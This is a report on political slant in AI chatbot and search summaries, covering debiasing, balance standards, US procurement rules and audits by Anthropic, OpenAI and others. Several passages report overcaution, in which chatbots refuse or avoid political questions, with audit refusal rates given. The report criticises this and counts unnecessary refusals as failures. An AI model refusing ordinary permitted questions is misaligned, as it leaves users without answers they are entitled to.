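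Models also struggle to undo slants that don't depend on loaded words. In *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, Liu (2026) had a model write nine slanted versions of each of 60 news articles without changing the facts, and recorded every edit. Some edits changed evaluative words, some made a person or group more prominent in the sentences, and others moved information up or down the article. Three other models then tried to identify the slant and rewrite each article more neutrally.

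The three models reversed only 4.4% to 6.8% of the edits overall, and 1.2% to 3.8% of the changes to order and emphasis. Even when a model had correctly identified the slant's type and direction, it reversed only 7.1% of the edits. Liu's measure is strict, since a rewrite could balance an article without reversing the edits, and stronger models might do better. But the results suggest that asking a model to "make this neutral" can leave most of the original framing in place.

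Automatic rewriting may also change text that doesn't need it. One of the models, Kimi-K2.6, flagged a framing problem in 75% of the unaltered articles. Some of those may have been slanted originally, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged only 17% of the same set.

### Keeping and attributing the sources' framing

The opposite approach is to keep the loaded language but attribute it to its source, because it would slant the answer if left unattributed. The minimum-wage answer could report that a restaurant association called the rise "a tax on hiring" and that a union called it "long overdue". Readers would see how each side talks about the policy and could tell those judgements apart from the chatbot's own account.

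Models may lose this language when they summarise. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarise news articles either faithfully or from a centrist, left-wing or right-wing perspective. The summaries tended to drift towards centrist framing, with Grok 4 the clearest exception. A single model scored the political framing of all the summaries. Since the models also tended to rate the original articles as centrist, the scores may exaggerate the drift. But if the drift is real, an answer that presents the union's and the employers' views may give readers mild versions of both and make the disagreement look smaller than it is.

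Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, assumed that journalists use or quote morally charged words on purpose, and designed a news summarization method to retain those words. The method preserved more of the original moral framing in automated tests and in evaluations by crowd workers and experts, without lowering the overall quality of the summaries.

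These evaluations assessed only the summaries, so they don't show how readers' opinions would change. A faithful summary of one slanted article will pass its slant on to the reader. To work as a safeguard, the method would have to draw on sources that disagree and attribute any charged words to them.

### Moving the summary down the page

Search engines can also change where the summary appears. In Xu and colleagues' experiment on health topics, half of the summaries appeared at the top of the results page and half in the middle. The average effects and the differences between the two positions imply the following shifts in attitude, on a six-point scale:

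| Summary | Shift when at the top | Shift when in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Stressing benefits | +0.45 | +0.30 |
| Stressing harms | −0.53 | −0.27 |

Moving the summary to the middle reduced the shift by about a third for benefits and about half for harms, but only the reduction for harms was statistically significant when the two were tested separately. Placement did not significantly affect people's support for policies or their intentions to consume the products.

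Placing the summaries lower on the page also made no detectable difference to how useful people found them, how far they trusted them or whether they wanted to switch them off. Agarwal and Sen found that overviews reduce clicks mainly when they appear at the very top. Together, these findings make lower placement one of the better-supported changes for search engines. A chatbot can't use it, because its answer is usually the only text on the screen.

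Balanced results lower on a page don't cancel out the effect of a one-sided text at the top. *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) studied the highlighted extracts that search engines place above their results. The 182 participants had no strong views on the topic they searched, which was school uniforms, intellectual property or whether obesity is a disease. Each saw an extract for or against a claim, followed by nine results that alternated between the two sides. They could open any of the pages, but their opinions still tended to follow the extract.

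They also adopted its reasoning. Someone who read that uniforms improve grades, for example, might then defend uniforms because they work rather than object to them as unfair. Bink and colleagues took the extracts from existing web pages rather than generating them with AI. Every results page showed an extract first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of highlighting a text from that of putting it first. The lesson for chatbots is to give competing framings similar prominence. A one-sided summary followed by a collapsed section called "other views" would probably do little to prevent opinion shift.

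### Letting users choose a perspective

When asked about the effects of the minimum wage, a chatbot could let readers choose an explanation from the perspective of a labour economist, a small-business owner or a trade unionist. Readers would then know which way the answer leaned, and those who wanted the best case for one side could get it. A model that adapts to a user's politics without being asked offers neither benefit.

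The main risk is that people will choose the perspective they already hold. Participants in Stray and colleagues' study only slightly preferred answers that took their own side to two-sided ones. In the history experiment, the liberal summary moved liberals and the conservative summary moved conservatives nearly 0.2 points further toward their own side. If everyone chose their own side's version, the gap between the two groups would widen by almost 0.4 points on the five-point scale, while the overall average might barely change.

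This estimate assumes that people react the same way to a slant they chose as to one researchers assigned them. They might instead discount a chosen slant more because they know about it, or trust it more because they picked it.

A menu could instead encourage people to read the side they disagree with. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that people changed their opinions more after talking with a chatbot that opposed their views than with either of two other types, one of which reinforced their views. The researchers suggest that people may explore disagreement more openly with a chatbot because they don't risk embarrassment. However, suggesting the opposing view by default would be a safeguard that deliberately increases opinion shift. Showing both perspectives together is easier to justify, and the reader could ask for more detail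 on either one.

### Costs in everyday use

The minimum-wage answer with two interpretations is more than three times as long as the original, and some readers will stop after the first paragraph of any long answer, which could eliminate the benefit. Suppose the first paragraph of a two-sided answer shifts readers' opinions by 0.21 points, as the liberal summaries did in the history experiment, and the second returns them to where they would have been after reading Wikipedia. If half of the readers stop after the first paragraph, the average shift will be about 0.10 points, the same as for the default summaries.

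A designer could reduce this problem by having the chatbot open with a sentence that covers both interpretations, such as "Restaurant jobs grew more slowly after the rise, but it's unclear how much of the slowdown the rise caused." A reader who stopped there would have a fair but incomplete answer.

Order could also influence people who read everything. In *From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), 483 people looked at a page of search results and listened to an AI-generated podcast on the same debated topic. Their opinions changed more when the podcast came first. The two always had the same slant or were both neutral, so the experiment shows that order can matter, but not which of two opposing paragraphs would have more influence. A company could randomise the order of the paragraphs to balance the effects across readers, but each reader might still lean towards whichever side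 came first.

Many questions don't need a second framing. Someone who asks for her state's minimum wage wants a figure, such as $15 an hour. Adding arguments about how the minimum wage affects jobs would waste her time and bring politics into a question that had none. It might also shift her opinion, if she hadn't thought of the minimum wage as controversial.

A chatbot needs a rule for when to show several framings, for instance only when the answer depends on a disputed interpretation or a value judgement. It would have to apply that rule consistently across political topics. If it added critics' objections to answers about wage rises but not to answers about tax cuts, each answer could look reasonable on its own while the answers together favoured one side.

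## Balance standards

A balance standard is a rule for how an answer must represent competing views or considerations. A chatbot that shows several framings needs such a rule to decide which to include and how much space to give each. But people who call for "balanced" answers can have quite different rules in mind, and a company that follows one may break another.

### Four meanings of balance

Equal space gives each side the same number of words. Evidence weighting gives each claim space in proportion to the evidence for it. Mirrored treatment means handling two requests alike when they differ only in political side. Coverage means including all the main views that reasonable people hold, without fixing how much space each gets.

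The four rules lead to different summaries of the Seattle General Strike:

| Rule | A summary that follows it |
|---|---|
| Equal space | Strikers saw the walkout as a peaceful act of solidarity with shipyard workers seeking higher pay. Mayor Ole Hanson saw it as an attempted revolution and threatened martial law to restore order. |
| Evidence weighting | About 65,000 workers stopped work to support striking shipyard workers. The strike was peaceful and ended without winning them a pay rise. Hanson called it an attempted revolution, but most historians disagree. |
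| Mirrored treatment | Tens of thousands of workers from many unions walked out in solidarity with shipyard workers who wanted higher pay. |
| Coverage | Many strikers wanted to help shipyard workers win higher pay, and some radicals hoped workers would come to run industry. National union leaders thought the strike would damage the labour movement. Hanson called it an attempted revolution. |

If the summary gives each side equal space, the mayor's view fills half of it, and a reader new to the subject might conclude that historians are evenly divided. If it weights views by evidence, the mayor's view gets only a clause, with a rebuttal. If it aims for coverage, it also includes the national union leaders, who belonged to the labour movement but opposed the strike and so have no obvious place in a two-sided format.

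The mirrored-treatment summary is one-sided, but the rule allows it if the chatbot is equally generous to protests that conservatives tend to admire, for instance by opening an account of a tax revolt with the taxpayers' reasons. Someone who asks only about Seattle would read the slanted account without the one that offsets it.

Evidence weighting works only for questions that evidence can answer. It can help determine whether the strike was an attempted revolution, but not whether workers should be free to shut down a city over pay. Coverage suits disputes about values better because nobody has to score the views. A sensible standard would therefore weight factual claims by evidence, cover the main views on values, and use mirrored requests to check that the chatbot does both consistently.

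Wikipedia's rule is to cover each view in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. This is a practical substitute for weighing the evidence, because editors don't have to judge the evidence themselves.

### The Fairness Doctrine

From 1949 to 1987, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, required them to cover controversial issues of public importance and give contrasting views a reasonable opportunity to be heard. This policy, the Fairness Doctrine, did not require equal time. A station could choose who spoke for the other side and broadcast them in a different programme.

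The FCC relied on complaints. A listener had to show that a station's overall programming had neglected a view, which was hard without monitoring the station for some time, and the FCC dismissed most complaints. When it upheld one, it could tell the station to provide airtime and could consider the station's record when deciding whether to renew its licence.

In 1967 the FCC applied the fairness doctrine to cigarette advertising, requiring stations that ran the advertisements to also broadcast a significant amount of anti-smoking material. Cigarette consumption per person fell over the next few years, although growing publicity about the health risks may explain some of the decline. The rule applied even when an advertisement made no false claims, which makes this the doctrine's closest parallel to an accurate but one-sided chatbot answer.

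In 1985 the FCC concluded that the fairness doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversial issues, since a station that avoided them was less likely to face a complaint. It based this conclusion largely on broadcasters' own accounts. News and talk programming on AM radio grew quickly after the FCC abandoned the doctrine, which fits its conclusion, but AM stations were also losing music listeners to FM.

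### Due impartiality in the UK

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, requires licensed broadcasters to present news with "due impartiality". The rules also cover other programmes about political or industrial controversy and current public policy. Impartiality means not favouring one side, and "due" means appropriate to the subject and the type of programme. Broadcasters don't have to divide time equally or represent every argument, but on major issues they must include an appropriately wide range of significant views and give them due weight. The rules therefore combine coverage of different views with something close to evidence weighting.

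Ofcom investigates after a broadcast, usually because someone has complained, and publishes its reasoning. It can fine a broadcaster, revoke its licence or order it to air Ofcom's findings. In 2019 it fined the Russian state-funded channel RT £200,000 for seven breaches, some of them in programmes about the Salisbury poisonings and the war in Syria.

### Fair balance in drug advertising

American advertisements for prescription drugs must balance claims of benefit with information about risks, even when every claim is true. Under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, a company can violate this requirement by describing a drug's benefits in much more depth than its side effects, or by printing the side effects where they are much harder to read.

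The FDA usually reviews advertisements after they appear. In 2015 the television personality Kim Kardashian praised a morning-sickness drug on Instagram without mentioning its risks. The FDA sent the manufacturer a warning letter, and she published a corrected post that included the risks.

In experiments on drug advertisements, Niro Sivanathan and Hemant Kakkar found in 2017 that people judged a drug's side effects less severe overall when the advertisement listed minor ones alongside serious ones. An answer that adds several weak objections to a strong one could make the strong one less persuasive in the same way.

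### What carries over to chatbots

The drug rule is the best model for regulating unintended slant because the FDA can apply it to true statements without proving that the company meant to mislead. It also covers prominence, so a company can't comply by putting the risks in tiny print. A chatbot rule could similarly forbid putting one side's case in the opening paragraph and the other's in a collapsed section.

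A fair-balance rule for chatbots would be easiest to apply to answers about medicines, because companies could use each drug's FDA-approved label, which lists its main risks. Nobody has a similar approved list of the facts that matter about the Seattle strike.

Ofcom's idea of "due" impartiality would also be useful. It would let a chatbot give a state's minimum wage without adding arguments about jobs, but require more care when someone asks whether a wage rise was a good idea.

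Outside news, British broadcasters can achieve balance over a series of linked programmes, provided they aim the programmes at a similar audience. Chatbot answers have no shared audience. If one user receives an account of a strike sympathetic to the strikers and another receives one sympathetic to the employers, the company's output is balanced overall, but neither user has read a balanced account. Even someone who read both accounts weeks apart might follow the later one, as most people did in Chong and Druckman's experiments.

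Enforcing balance standards through complaints would also work poorly. A broadcaster's critics can watch the same programme as its audience, but usually only the user sees a chatbot's answer, and she may not notice its slant. The chatbot may also word its answer differently when an investigator repeats the question. A regulator would need to test large samples of answers instead of waiting for complaints.

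The Fairness Doctrine may have led broadcasters to avoid controversial issues. Its requirement to cover those issues was supposed to prevent this, but the FCC rarely enforced it. The risk of avoidance is greater for chatbots, because a company can easily make its model refuse political questions. A balance standard for chatbots should therefore count unnecessary refusals as failures.

The fairness doctrine rested on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, which doesn't apply to chatbots. A compulsory balance rule for chatbots would also face constitutional objections in the United States.

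### What the US government requires when it buys AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

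The order's truth-seeking principle is close to evidence weighting, but neither it nor the neutrality principle requires equal space or coverage of the main views. GPT-4o's default summary of the Seattle strike would probably comply with both principles, because its facts are correct and the order bans partisan judgments only when the developer builds them in intentionally. The broader requirement to be a neutral tool might cover latent bias, but the word "manipulate" also suggests intent. The order is therefore better suited to deliberate steering than to unintended slant.

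Even deliberate steering can be acceptable if the vendor is open about it. The order told officials to let vendors comply by disclosing ideological judgments through documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives its model. If a vendor breaches its contract and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can terminate it and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

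In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued in December 2025, Office of Management and Budget (OMB) director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. Vendors must supply some information in every purchase, and agencies can request more.

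| When agencies request it | What the vendor provides |
|---|---|
| Every purchase | An acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, system or data, user guides, and a way to report answers that violate the principles |
| When an agency wants more assurance | For example, system prompts, details of content filters, changes made to comply with foreign rules, results of bias tests, or features that cite sources |

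The example of a bias test in the OMB's guidance uses paired prompts on political topics, which would check whether a model treats opposing sides alike. But an agency doesn't have to request such a test, and the guidance sets no failing score. An agency could therefore follow the rules and buy a model without seeing a measurement of its political slant.

In *Lawfare*, Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies must add the requirements to an existing contract only "to the extent practicable", though they should do so before using an option to extend the contract. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the OMB renews it.

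One strength is that agencies can adapt their requests to how they will use the model. The OMB notes that ideological neutrality will probably matter less than truth-seeking for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, and that agencies may want more documentation for models the public will use.

### How agencies applied the rules in 2026

In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) instructed its contracting officers to build the OMB's requirements into their planning and solicitations. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, had more difficulty turning the principles into a contract clause. Its wording on neutrality changed considerably over three versions:

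| Version | What contractors had to do |
|---|---|
| March draft | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system was neutral and did not favour "ideological dogmas", with DEI as the example |
| June draft | Ensure that the system complied, with no allowance for effort and no mention of DEI |
| Final clause, October | Use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |

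The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), also omitted the order's exception for judgments that users prompt. Read literally, the draft could have penalised a contractor for designing a model to write a conservative account of the Seattle strike when a user asks for one.

The June draft listed ways ideological content might enter a system, including the choice of training data, later training, system prompts and the documents a model retrieves (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Covering retrieval was sensible because a one-sided choice of sources can slant an answer.

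Contractors objected that they could not control all this, especially when another company had built the model. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quotes a trade coalition as saying that contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined three other civil-society organisations in asking the GSA to remove the "ill-defined" principles.

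The final GSA clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it no longer bans partisan or ideological judgments and mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles". In *'Hallelujah'*, Will (2026) quotes the legal scholar Jessica Tillipman, who welcomed the change and called the original requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually".

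The government can run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. Contractors must report any change that materially increases bias in the model's output within seven days. If the government terminates a contract for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs can't exceed 25% of the affected order.

"Unsolicited ideological content" is the closest these rules come to describing latent bias, because it refers to something the user didn't request. But Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Will that ideological content "could mean very different things to different people". An official could apply the phrase to a summary that praises the strikers' solidarity, or to one that merely mentions their reasons.

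The choice of test questions could therefore matter more than the wording of the clause. The June draft would have let the government keep its tests secret unless it used a finding of bias against the contractor. Secrecy makes it harder for a company to train its model to pass, but also hides which kind of balance the government is measuring.

The Pentagon has kept more of the original language. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that on 20 October it issued templates for applying the Unbiased AI Principles to its purchases. Compliance is mandatory, though each part of the department can adapt the wording to the purchase and its risks. A company that sells the same model to several agencies may therefore face different contract terms on neutrality.

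These rules apply only to government purchases, but they could affect the public if companies adjust a model for federal buyers and then use it in their consumer chatbots.

### False balance

A rule that requires answers to present both sides can make an answer less accurate overall, even if each sentence is true. The result can be false balance, which means giving two positions equal standing when the evidence doesn't support them equally. The best-known evidence comes from climate reporting. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff published an analysis of 636 articles on global warming that ran in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation explained it, although climate scientists had largely converged on a human contribution. Maxwell Boykoff later found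 that such coverage had become much rarer in leading American newspapers by 2006, so trying to be fair doesn't inevitably lead to false balance.

Experiments suggest that false balance makes it harder for readers to recognize expert consensus. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many economists agreed or disagreed with various claims. Those who also read a comment from an economist on each side were less able to tell strong agreement from a divided field, even though they had seen the numbers. In 2022 Megan Imundo and David Rapp found a similar problem with arguments about climate change, and a statement about the weight of the evidence helped counteract it.

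These findings are strong evidence against giving positions equal space on factual questions, but not against weighting them by evidence, which would give a fringe position a brief mention or none. An answer needs to do more than state how many experts agree, since Koehler's participants had that information and still misjudged the consensus. It should probably also avoid following a strong consensus with a vivid quotation from each side.

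Under British broadcasting rules, impartiality doesn't excuse leaving a false claim unchallenged. In 2018 Ofcom found that the BBC had broken Ofcom's accuracy rules by letting the former chancellor Nigel Lawson claim, without challenge, that global temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous decade.

### Choosing the sides

Even when a chatbot weights views by evidence, someone must still decide which views about values it should cover. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "reasonable pluralism" for the diversity of reasonable but conflicting views in a free society. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) adapt this idea into a technique in which chatbots would present all the reasonable views on a question. They note that Rawls deliberately left "reasonable" vague, so developers would have to decide which views qualify.

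Drawing the line between fact and ideology can be political. The 2025 executive order classes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as DEI concepts and calls DEI a destructive ideology. Whether employers treat similar applicants differently because of race is partly a factual question that researchers can study. A chatbot that reported the research accurately could satisfy the order's truth-seeking principle, but an official could still consider its answer ideological.

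Companies can reduce this problem by publishing their criteria before they apply them. For example, a view could qualify if a substantial share of the public, a major party or a significant group of scholars holds it. For the Seattle strike, the scholarly criterion would admit the national union leaders' objections, because historians discuss them, and exclude a conspiracy theory that nobody serious defends.

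Any such rule will favour established positions over new or unpopular ones. It would have disadvantaged early campaigners against slavery. But a published criterion at least lets critics point out which views it excludes, and they can't do that when a model selects views without explanation.

### Differences between countries

A standard based on mainstream views will give different results in different countries. In Harrison (2025), *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, a Google model asked about capital punishment gives strong arguments from both sides and notes that American states remain divided. That seems fair for an American reader. In Germany, where the constitution abolished the death penalty and no major party wants it back, the same answer might look like an attempt to reopen the question.

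A chatbot could adapt its coverage to the user's country without changing the facts. For example, it might describe the American debate to a German who asks about Texas, without assuming that German opinion is equally split. This works less well where a government suppresses debate, because the views people can safely express may not reflect what they believe. A company that used only the permitted views would help the government define which views are acceptable.

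Adapting a model to each country can also conflict with purchasing rules. OMB guidance lets American agencies ask vendors about any changes they have made to comply with foreign regulations. It doesn't forbid such changes, but a company that adjusts one model for several governments may have to explain to each why its standard of balance differs elsewhere.

### Facts that seem partisan

Companies could avoid defining the sides by asking readers whether an answer seems slanted. In a study Harrison describes, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate how 24 models from eight companies answered 30 political questions. On 18 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the answers leaned left. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, and xAI's came second despite the company's emphasis on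 unbiased answers.

One answer, from an Alibaba model, argued for abolishing the death penalty because executions allow no second chances. It didn't mention victims' families or possible deterrence. Readers saw it as left-leaning, which suggests that people can sometimes notice omissions on a familiar issue. When the researchers told models to be neutral, readers found the answers less biased and of higher quality, and said they trusted them more.

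Perceived slant is a poor standard for factual claims. Hall acknowledges that correct answers may not seem neutral and that neutral-seeming answers may be wrong. If many people associate a well-supported finding with one party, a company that wanted better ratings would have to soften it. The neutral answers also used words such as "complex" and "careful" more often, and a model could learn to add them without changing which facts it selects.

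A political campaign against a chatbot could make it fail a standard based on perceived slant, even if the model didn't change. In the experiment on economic misconceptions, DiGiuseppe and Robison found that directional warnings made both Republicans and Democrats more likely to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party, though both talked with the same model.

Reader ratings are useful for identifying answers that may need closer inspection. If conservatives object to an answer about the Seattle strike, staff can check whether it omits the disruption to residents, and should add this if it is relevant to the question. But they shouldn't remove an accurate statement just because some readers dislike its implications.

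### Approximating neutrality

Some critics argue that no balance standard can succeed because neutrality is impossible. Fisher and colleagues argue that the centre of the political spectrum is also a political position, and that refusing to take a position tends to favour whoever is already stronger. They add that neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance, that not everyone shares. Testing for neutrality is also difficult, they argue, because nobody can know a developer's intentions or predict all of an answer's consequences. They say training data and human feedback introduce further biases.

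Setting a balance standard is difficult partly because neutrality has several meanings. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) summarises Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and his argument that they can't all hold at once. A company can aim to favour neither side and follow an even-handed procedure, while its answers still help one side more. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible. Opinion shift is an effect, so his argument applies to choosing a baseline, because no informative answer can leave every reader's opinion exactly where every alternative would have left it.

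These arguments rule out a perfect standard, but a standard can still be useful for comparing answers. For example, an answer that gives both the strikers' reasons and the disruption the strike caused is more balanced than one that gives only the reasons, even if no version is perfectly neutral. Fisher and colleagues take a similar view, borrowing the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

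They propose eight ways to approximate it and judge each by its usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness to different viewpoints, and respect for users' control over what they read. Applied to the Seattle strike, the techniques would work roughly like this:

| Technique | What happens when someone asks about the strike | What it lacks, according to Fisher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | Usefulness, user control |
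| Avoidance | It gives related facts without answering directly | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all the reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | It gives a slanted answer and labels the slant | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives every user much the same answer | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | It matches the answer to each user's politics | Safety, fairness |
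| System transparency | The company describes the chatbot's overall slant | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Different chatbots give different accounts | Safety, clarity |

Uniform neutrality appears to have the fewest drawbacks, but it would do little about latent bias. Formally, it requires M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), where M is the chatbot, x is the question, and K and L are information about two users. A chatbot that gave everyone the same liberal-leaning summary of the strike would meet this requirement. Mirrored treatment compares answers to two opposing requests rather than answers given to two users.

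Reasonable pluralism deals with the slant more directly, but the answers can be long and can give weak views undeserved credibility. To avoid this false balance, answers need to weight each view by the evidence for it.

Refusal is the easiest technique to implement. According to *Embracing Contradiction*, Fisher and colleagues tested nine models on 7,314 political queries and found that refusal scored 100% for safety but poorly for usefulness. Refusal can also introduce bias. A chatbot that explains why the Seattle strike was justified but refuses to explain why it wasn't could still favour the strikers, even if it carefully qualifies the answer it gives.

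## Auditing answers for slant

An output audit scores a chatbot's answers for slant without measuring any reader's opinion. A company can audit answers on hundreds of topics after every update, which would be unrealistic with reader trials. It can also use an audit to check whether a chatbot follows a balance standard, as long as the audit measures the kind of balance the standard requires.

### How an output audit works

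Suppose a company audits whether its chatbot describes protests fairly. The auditors can't tell from questions about strikes alone whether the chatbot favours strikers or is generous to all protesters, so they should also ask about protests that conservatives tend to admire, such as tax revolts. The wording should resemble what users type, and more users will probably ask what the Seattle strike was than whether it was justified. Andrew Hall told Harrison that the political quizzes some researchers give to models don't resemble how people use those models.

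As in a reader trial, the auditors then collect several answers to each question. If one answer in five is slanted, they have an 80% chance of missing the slant with one answer and about an 11% chance with ten.

People or another language model can score the answers against written criteria, ideally with the chatbots' names hidden. Auditors should report the scores by topic as well as overall, because a single model can lean left on one topic and right on another, as Aldahoul and colleagues found.

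### Paired prompts graded by a model

Paired prompts are two requests that are identical except for political side. An auditor could ask a chatbot to argue that the Seattle strikers were right, ask it again to argue that they were wrong, and compare the two essays. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of six models with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from current American politics. The requests included persuasive essays, funny stories and assessments of evidence.

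Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the six models, graded all the answers. To count as even-handed, the two answers in a pair had to be similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair with three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and two Claude models scored between 94% and 97%, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. The grader also recorded refusals and whether answers acknowledged opposing views. Llama 4 refused most often (9%), and Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers.

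Anthropic was auditing its own products against its competitors'. It ran the Claude models with their usual system prompt, which tells them to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the scores. It also published the questions and the grader's instructions, so others can repeat the test under different conditions.

The even-handedness score doesn't show which side a model favours. A model that wrote worse essays for conservatives in 5% of pairs would score 95%, and so would a model that did the same to liberals. The test also reveals little about latent bias, because most of the requests are for one side's case. A model could write equally good essays for and against the Seattle strikers, yet still begin its default summary of the strike with the strikers' solidarity.

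Anthropic has kept using the test. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) reports 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

The improvement came from requests for humorous stories with a political point and requests to convince the user of a position. In both cases the user has asked for a slant, so a higher score is weak evidence that default answers have improved. The 2026 scores also aren't strictly comparable with those from 2025, because Anthropic has updated the test, which changed earlier models' scores.

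### Graded criteria for kinds of bias

An auditor can also score each answer on its own against a list of ways to be biased. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts, with five versions of a question on each of 100 topics. The versions range from liberal and emotionally charged, through neutral, to conservative and emotionally charged. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

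| Kind of bias | What the grader looks for |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts |
| User escalation | Echoing and amplifying the user's political stance |
| Personal political expression | Presenting political opinions as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one legitimate perspective or omitting others, when the user hasn't asked for one side |
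| Political refusals | Declining a political question without a valid reason |

Asymmetric coverage is the kind of bias closest to framing. OpenAI says an answer can be biased through one-sided framing or selective evidence "even when individual facts are correct". Asymmetric coverage was also one of the three most frequent kinds of bias, along with personal opinions and escalation.

Each answer received a score from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased). Worst-case scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and the newer GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones.

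OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all answers showed signs of political bias. That total includes answers about recipes and computer code, so if 5% of answers concerned politics, up to 0.2% of those could be biased. A rate of 0.01% would also mean 100,000 biased answers per billion. A grader looking for political bias might also overlook an answer like GPT-4o's default summary of the Seattle strike, which reads like an encyclopedia entry.

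OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, refers to the 2025 test and gives no newer scores.

### Ratings by people of different parties

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, who work at universities rather than for a developer, had people judge the answers instead. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), participants compared anonymised answers from different models side by side, making 180,126 evaluations in total. That is about 18 per person, and 250 for each combination of model and topic.

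Unlike Anthropic's even-handedness score, the ratings show which way people think a model leans, and the two parties largely agreed on the direction. Harrison reports that Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven. This agreement makes the ratings harder to dismiss than complaints from one party would be. However, the average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

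Seeing two answers together can also help people notice omissions. If one answer about the death penalty mentions victims' families and the other doesn't, the gap is obvious. But the comparison won't reveal a fact that every model leaves out, and people are less likely to notice that a fact is missing if they have never heard of the event it concerns.

Cost is the main obstacle to repeating such ratings; Hall told Harrison that surveys this large were too expensive to run regularly. He suggested surveying small groups and training a model on their ratings, though he said AI could not yet predict people's perceptions accurately. The two-sided answers that Stray and colleagues tested in 2026 came from a newer study of this type. That study measured whether people on each side approved of an answer, and a company can aim for approval from both sides at once.

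### Independent audits in 2026

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* published a test of six models on political questions. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports what share of each model's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. Four of the companies had also appeared in Anthropic's test, with earlier models:

| Company | Even-handed on paired prompts, November 2025 | Only left-leaning arguments, June 2026 |
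|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |

The companies come in the same order in both columns, but Google and OpenAI are 8 points apart in the first and 73 in the second. A likely explanation is that the tests measured different kinds of balance. Anthropic checked whether a chatbot treated paired prompts from opposing sides alike, while the *Post* checked whether a single answer covered both sides, so a chatbot can pass the first test and fail the second. Newer models probably don't explain the difference, since Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% on paired prompts only two months before the *Post*'s results.

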